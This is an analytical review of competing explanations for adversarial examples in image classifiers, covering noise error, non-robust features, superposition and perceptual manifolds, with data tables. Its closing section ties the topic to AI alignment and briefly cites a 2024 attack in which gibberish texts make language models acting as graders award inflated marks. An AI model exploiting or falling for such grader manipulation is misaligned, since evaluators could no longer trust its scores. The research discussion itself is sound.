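Closer errors that the attack missed could account for much of it. Sutton and colleagues note that following one gradient direction gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the nearest error were at about three-fifths of the attack's length, 2,000 random perturbations 10 times as long as the attack would have an even chance of including at least one that changed the network's answer. In one of their examples, a picture of a cat, the attack needed a length of 1.94 to change the answer, and 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations also changed it. A flat boundary with that error rate would lie at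 0.61, less than a third of the distance the attack found. Running PGD on the same networks would help separate the two explanations. Finding an error near 0.61 would support the flat boundary, but failing to find one would be harder to interpret.

On ImageNet, the same reasoning would require errors about 11 times nearer than the attack found. This is a large gap, but only a small share of images flipped. Some of these may already have been closer to the boundary than the attack could measure, because it moved in steps of about 0.02.

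### Does training on noise help?

The papers also differ on whether noise training makes networks more robust to attack. Ford et al. report a moderate gain. Sutton and colleagues trained networks with several strengths of random noise, again on nine two-class CIFAR-10 problems. With the strongest noise drawn from a ball, equivalent to σ of about 0.58, average test accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, and the median share of images vulnerable to attack rose from 90% to 98%. Successful attack perturbations had an average length of 0.91 without noise training, 0.51 with the weakest noise and 0.99 with the strongest.

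These results are compatible with a moderate gain at short distances. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any step up to length 5 changed the answer, so an image whose nearest error moved from a distance of 0.5 to 1 would still count as vulnerable. Ford et al., by contrast, tested the networks against small changes.

The attack lengths are also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues' results suggest that training of this kind makes networks more nearly linear around an image. A single gradient then points more directly at the boundary, so the measured length can fall even if the boundary has not moved. Sutton and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which strong noise makes the network misclassify some images that were already near the boundary. The test excludes those images, which raises the average length. The experiment shows that accuracy clearly fell, but not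 whether noise training moved the boundary.

### Noise as a check on defences

Ford et al. recommend error in noise as a practical measure for evaluating defences against adversarial examples. Finding the exact adversarial distance is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, but measuring error in noise only requires adding noise to images and counting the network's mistakes.

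*Adversarial Examples as a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tests several published ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and randomly resizing the image. None of them improved accuracy. Other researchers had already shown that these defences did not work. The defences had only seemed to work because they made gradients useless to an attacker while leaving the errors in place. Testing in noise would have exposed this problem because sampling noise requires no gradients.

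A real gain in robustness to small changes can come with lower accuracy in noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was more robust to small changes in each pixel, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The robust network appears to have learned a threshold that turns every pixel either black or white, and the half-space model does not describe such a network. If the threshold is halfway between black and white, a change of 0.3 in every pixel has no effect on a black-and-white digit, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of pixels past the threshold, or 37 of the 784 in a digit.

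Passing a noise test is weak evidence that there are no errors close to the clean image. If a CIFAR-10 classifier makes no mistakes on 2,000 noisy copies of an image, its noise error rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. If the decision boundary is flat, this implies that the nearest error is at least about one-nineteenth of the noise's length away, or 0.30 at σ = 0.1. Ruling out an error at one-tenth of the noise's length would take about 200 million copies without a mistake. If the boundary may be curved, no practical number of noisy copies can rule out an error close to the clean image.

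## Competing explanations from 2019 to 2026

The half-space formula uses a network's error rate in noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error. It doesn't explain why the network makes errors in noise, or why its decision boundary has the orientation it does. Later explanations of adversarial examples mostly address these questions, so both they and the noise argument can be true.

### Patterns that people do not notice

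In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to predictive patterns in the images. For example, photographs of cats might share a faint texture that predicts the label well but nobody notices. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use the texture as readily as ears or a tail. An attacker can then reverse the texture with a change too small to see.

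They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the permitted distance, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. Non-robust features are useful but fail this second test.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and used PGD to alter its training images so that it assigned each one to a chosen new class. They moved each CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.5. They then labelled every altered image with its new class, so a picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. The table gives its accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet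 sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with each class relabelled as the next | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most convincing because every dog picture there has the same wrong label. A network that had learned what dogs look like from those pictures would mislabel nearly every real dog and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied mainly on the tiny alterations, and those must contain patterns that also occur in normal images. Random labels are a weaker test because PGD can also add a little of the new class's visible features.

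Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with partial success. They built training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was 48% accurate against changes of length 0.25, compared with 4% after ordinary training on the original images and 82% after adversarial training.

Not every adversarial example depends on useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that reflect quirks of one classifier rather than any property of the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed and said they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats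 "adversarial bugs" as a separate category.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them with four methods. Three of these learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could work from what each network had learned. With every method, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy of the original images, while non-robust features gave as little as 31% with some methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" images had limited robustness against stronger attacks. I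 think these results weaken the claim that non-robust features capture something general about cats and dogs. They do less to weaken the explanation of ordinary classifiers, which do train with labels.

### What the noise argument leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues say that a classifier's performance in noise gives a natural explanation of its adversarial examples, but object that the noise argument does not explain that performance. Non-robust features could explain it. Suppose two classes differ along a single direction in image space, with centres 0.5 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. A flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies 99.4% of clean images correctly, so training for accuracy favours it. But a typical image is only 0.25 from the boundary, and a change of length 0.5 moves an image from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. Gaussian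 noise with σ = 0.2 widens the spread and lowers accuracy to 87%. This useful but fragile direction is responsible for both the errors in noise and the nearby adversarial examples, and the half-space formula relates the two.

The noise argument also doesn't explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Two networks can have the same error rate in noise even if their boundaries lie in unrelated directions. If they did, a step straight towards one boundary in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would move only about 1/55 of its length towards the other, so transfer would be rare.

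If networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, their boundaries face similar directions. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on relabelled images from the last row of the table. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. Nakkiran's constructed bugs fit the same trend because they do not transfer, and new networks cannot learn to classify normal images from them.

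The online journal *Distill* published this exchange in August 2019. In it, Dan Hendrycks and Ford et al. (2019) co-author Justin Gilmer argued that non-robust features were a special case of a familiar problem, in which networks rely on superficial regularities in their training data and fail when an attacker, noise or fog changes those regularities. On this view, adversarial examples are to be expected in networks that fail in noise, and researchers should test against a much wider range of changes.

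Engstrom and colleagues agreed about the wider tests and accepted that errors in noise could come from useful non-robust features. But they replied that most researchers had seen these errors as a shortcoming that would disappear as models improved. If the errors come from patterns that help accuracy, training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. I see little disagreement between the two accounts, because Ilyas and colleagues supply a cause for part of the general kind of failure that Hendrycks and Gilmer describe.

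### Overlapping features inside the network

Another group of explanations concerns how networks store features. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of m numbers, or a point in m dimensions. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a feature such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in this space. Only m directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so if a network stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

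Overlap distorts what the network reads. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, then reading feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Normal images activate few features at once, which keeps the sum small. An attacker can adjust many features slightly so that their overlaps all push the reading the same way.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness. Adversarial training changed the amount of superposition both in those networks and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this effect to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In its account,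 adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. On average, the dropped features had overlapped with others more than the ones the network kept.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct answer for any input. Each input contains evidence for k classes, the correct label is the class with the most evidence, and the network must pass this evidence through m dimensions. With m = k, a thousand attempted attacks produced no errors. With m = 2, accuracy under attacks of a fixed size fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The directions of the attacks found by PGD also closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1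 would be a perfect match).

All of this is consistent with the noise argument. A network that reproduces the rule exactly also makes no errors in noise, so both explanations predict that it has no adversarial examples.

The artificial task is more informative about transfer. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the parts of the input varied independently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When a fixed pattern governed which parts occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Stevinson and colleagues therefore trace transfer to the data, as Ilyas and colleagues do, but they also show how the data could shape the network's internal geometry.

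### Does the bottleneck separate noise from attacks?

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the output. They attacked each network with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark of degraded images. The first three columns of results give accuracy in percent. The last column, which I calculated, is accuracy on degraded images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

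| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean | Under attack | Degraded | Degraded ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 | 0.87 |

As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on degraded images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues infer that adversarial vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity, because such an effect would have lowered both figures together. This inference does not go as far as saying that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are unrelated, which would be a serious problem for Ford et al.

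The table doesn't support that conclusion. The narrow networks were less accurate on both clean and degraded images, and the last column shows that degradation reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion as it did for the wide networks.

The noise argument also predicts low accuracy under attack in every row. A change of 2/255 in each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 0.43. Under the half-space model, an image is that far from its nearest error only if the network misclassifies fewer than about one in 100,000 noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.1. Networks that get 23% to 50% of degraded images wrong are unlikely to have such a low error rate on many images. This comparison is rough because CIFAR-10-C includes blur and weather as well as noise, and its averages don't show differences between images. A proper test would measure noise error and adversarial distance for each image,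 as Ford et al. did, and check whether the bottleneck changes the relation between them.

The results fit less well with superposition as a general cause. Between the narrowest and the widest bottleneck, the average overlap between class directions in the final layer fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two points. The overlaps also became worse predictors of an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target, with the correlation falling from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. Something other than overlap in the final layer must make the widest network so fragile, possibly overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not necessary.

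### Regions that fill image space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the network's gradient until its confidence passes 90%.

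The participation ratio measures the size of the set by counting the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction, the ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of CIFAR-10's image space. For an ordinary network, it was about 3,060. Natural images of one class scored about 10, or about 20 on a different measure of dimension. On ImageNet, the ratio for an ordinary network was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

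Most images that the network confidently classifies as a cat therefore look like static to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the set of such images is so large that it comes close to every image, including every picture of a dog, and that this causes adversarial examples. If they are right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension did fall as accuracy under attack rose, but the most robust networks still had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250. In one of these, which was 71% accurate under attack, a person could recognise samples from the classes with the lowest ratios (deer, dog and horse, at 80 to 140).

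The correlation between dimension and robustness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measurements are not independent. The sampling procedure is an attack on an image of noise. If a network is fragile, the attack barely has to change the noise, so the samples stay about as spread out as their random starting points and the participation ratio is near its maximum. A high ratio therefore partly measures fragility. Adversarial training, the leading defence, could also produce the correlation by making networks robust and shrinking these sets through separate mechanisms. An experiment that reduced the dimension directly and then measured robustness would be more informative.

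Dimension does not determine robustness on its own, either. One of the networks was 43% accurate under attack even though its sets had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. This is possible because a set's dimension does not determine its distance from a given photograph. For example, a half-space has the full dimension of image space whether its boundary is 0.1 or 10 from the photograph.

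Salvatore and colleagues object that earlier explanations relied on the number of pixel values, which is fixed, or the dimension of the data, which is low, rather than the dimension of the perceptual manifold, which training can change. They include Ford et al. in this criticism, but it applies better to the concentration bounds of 2018. The half-space formula in Ford et al. has no dimension term and depends on the noise error rate, which differs between networks and which training can reduce. The formula also describes the boundary near one photograph, whereas the perceptual manifold extends across image space.

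### From image noise to AI alignment

Salvatore and colleagues see adversarial examples as a "prototypical warmup problem" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. After more than a decade of work, networks still confidently misjudge images that no person would misjudge, and making a more powerful system behave well on all possible inputs may be even harder. They think language models probably have a similar weakness, with vast numbers of gibberish texts that would make a model confidently predict any given next word. They cite a 2024 attack that exploits such texts to make language models acting as graders award better marks.

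A low error rate on ordinary or random inputs does not ensure good behaviour on inputs found by strong optimisation. Image classifiers are an unusually clear example, because PGD can find errors very close to an image even when the network correctly classifies nearly all noisy copies of it. Ford et al. make the related point that a model which still fails on randomly degraded inputs will also fail against an attacker.

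The analogy is weakest for the noise argument's numerical results, which depend on Gaussian noise, Euclidean distance and a nearly flat boundary. Written text has no obvious equivalent of any of these. Small changes can also alter the right answer in text more easily than in images. A panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda, but adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse what the system should do.
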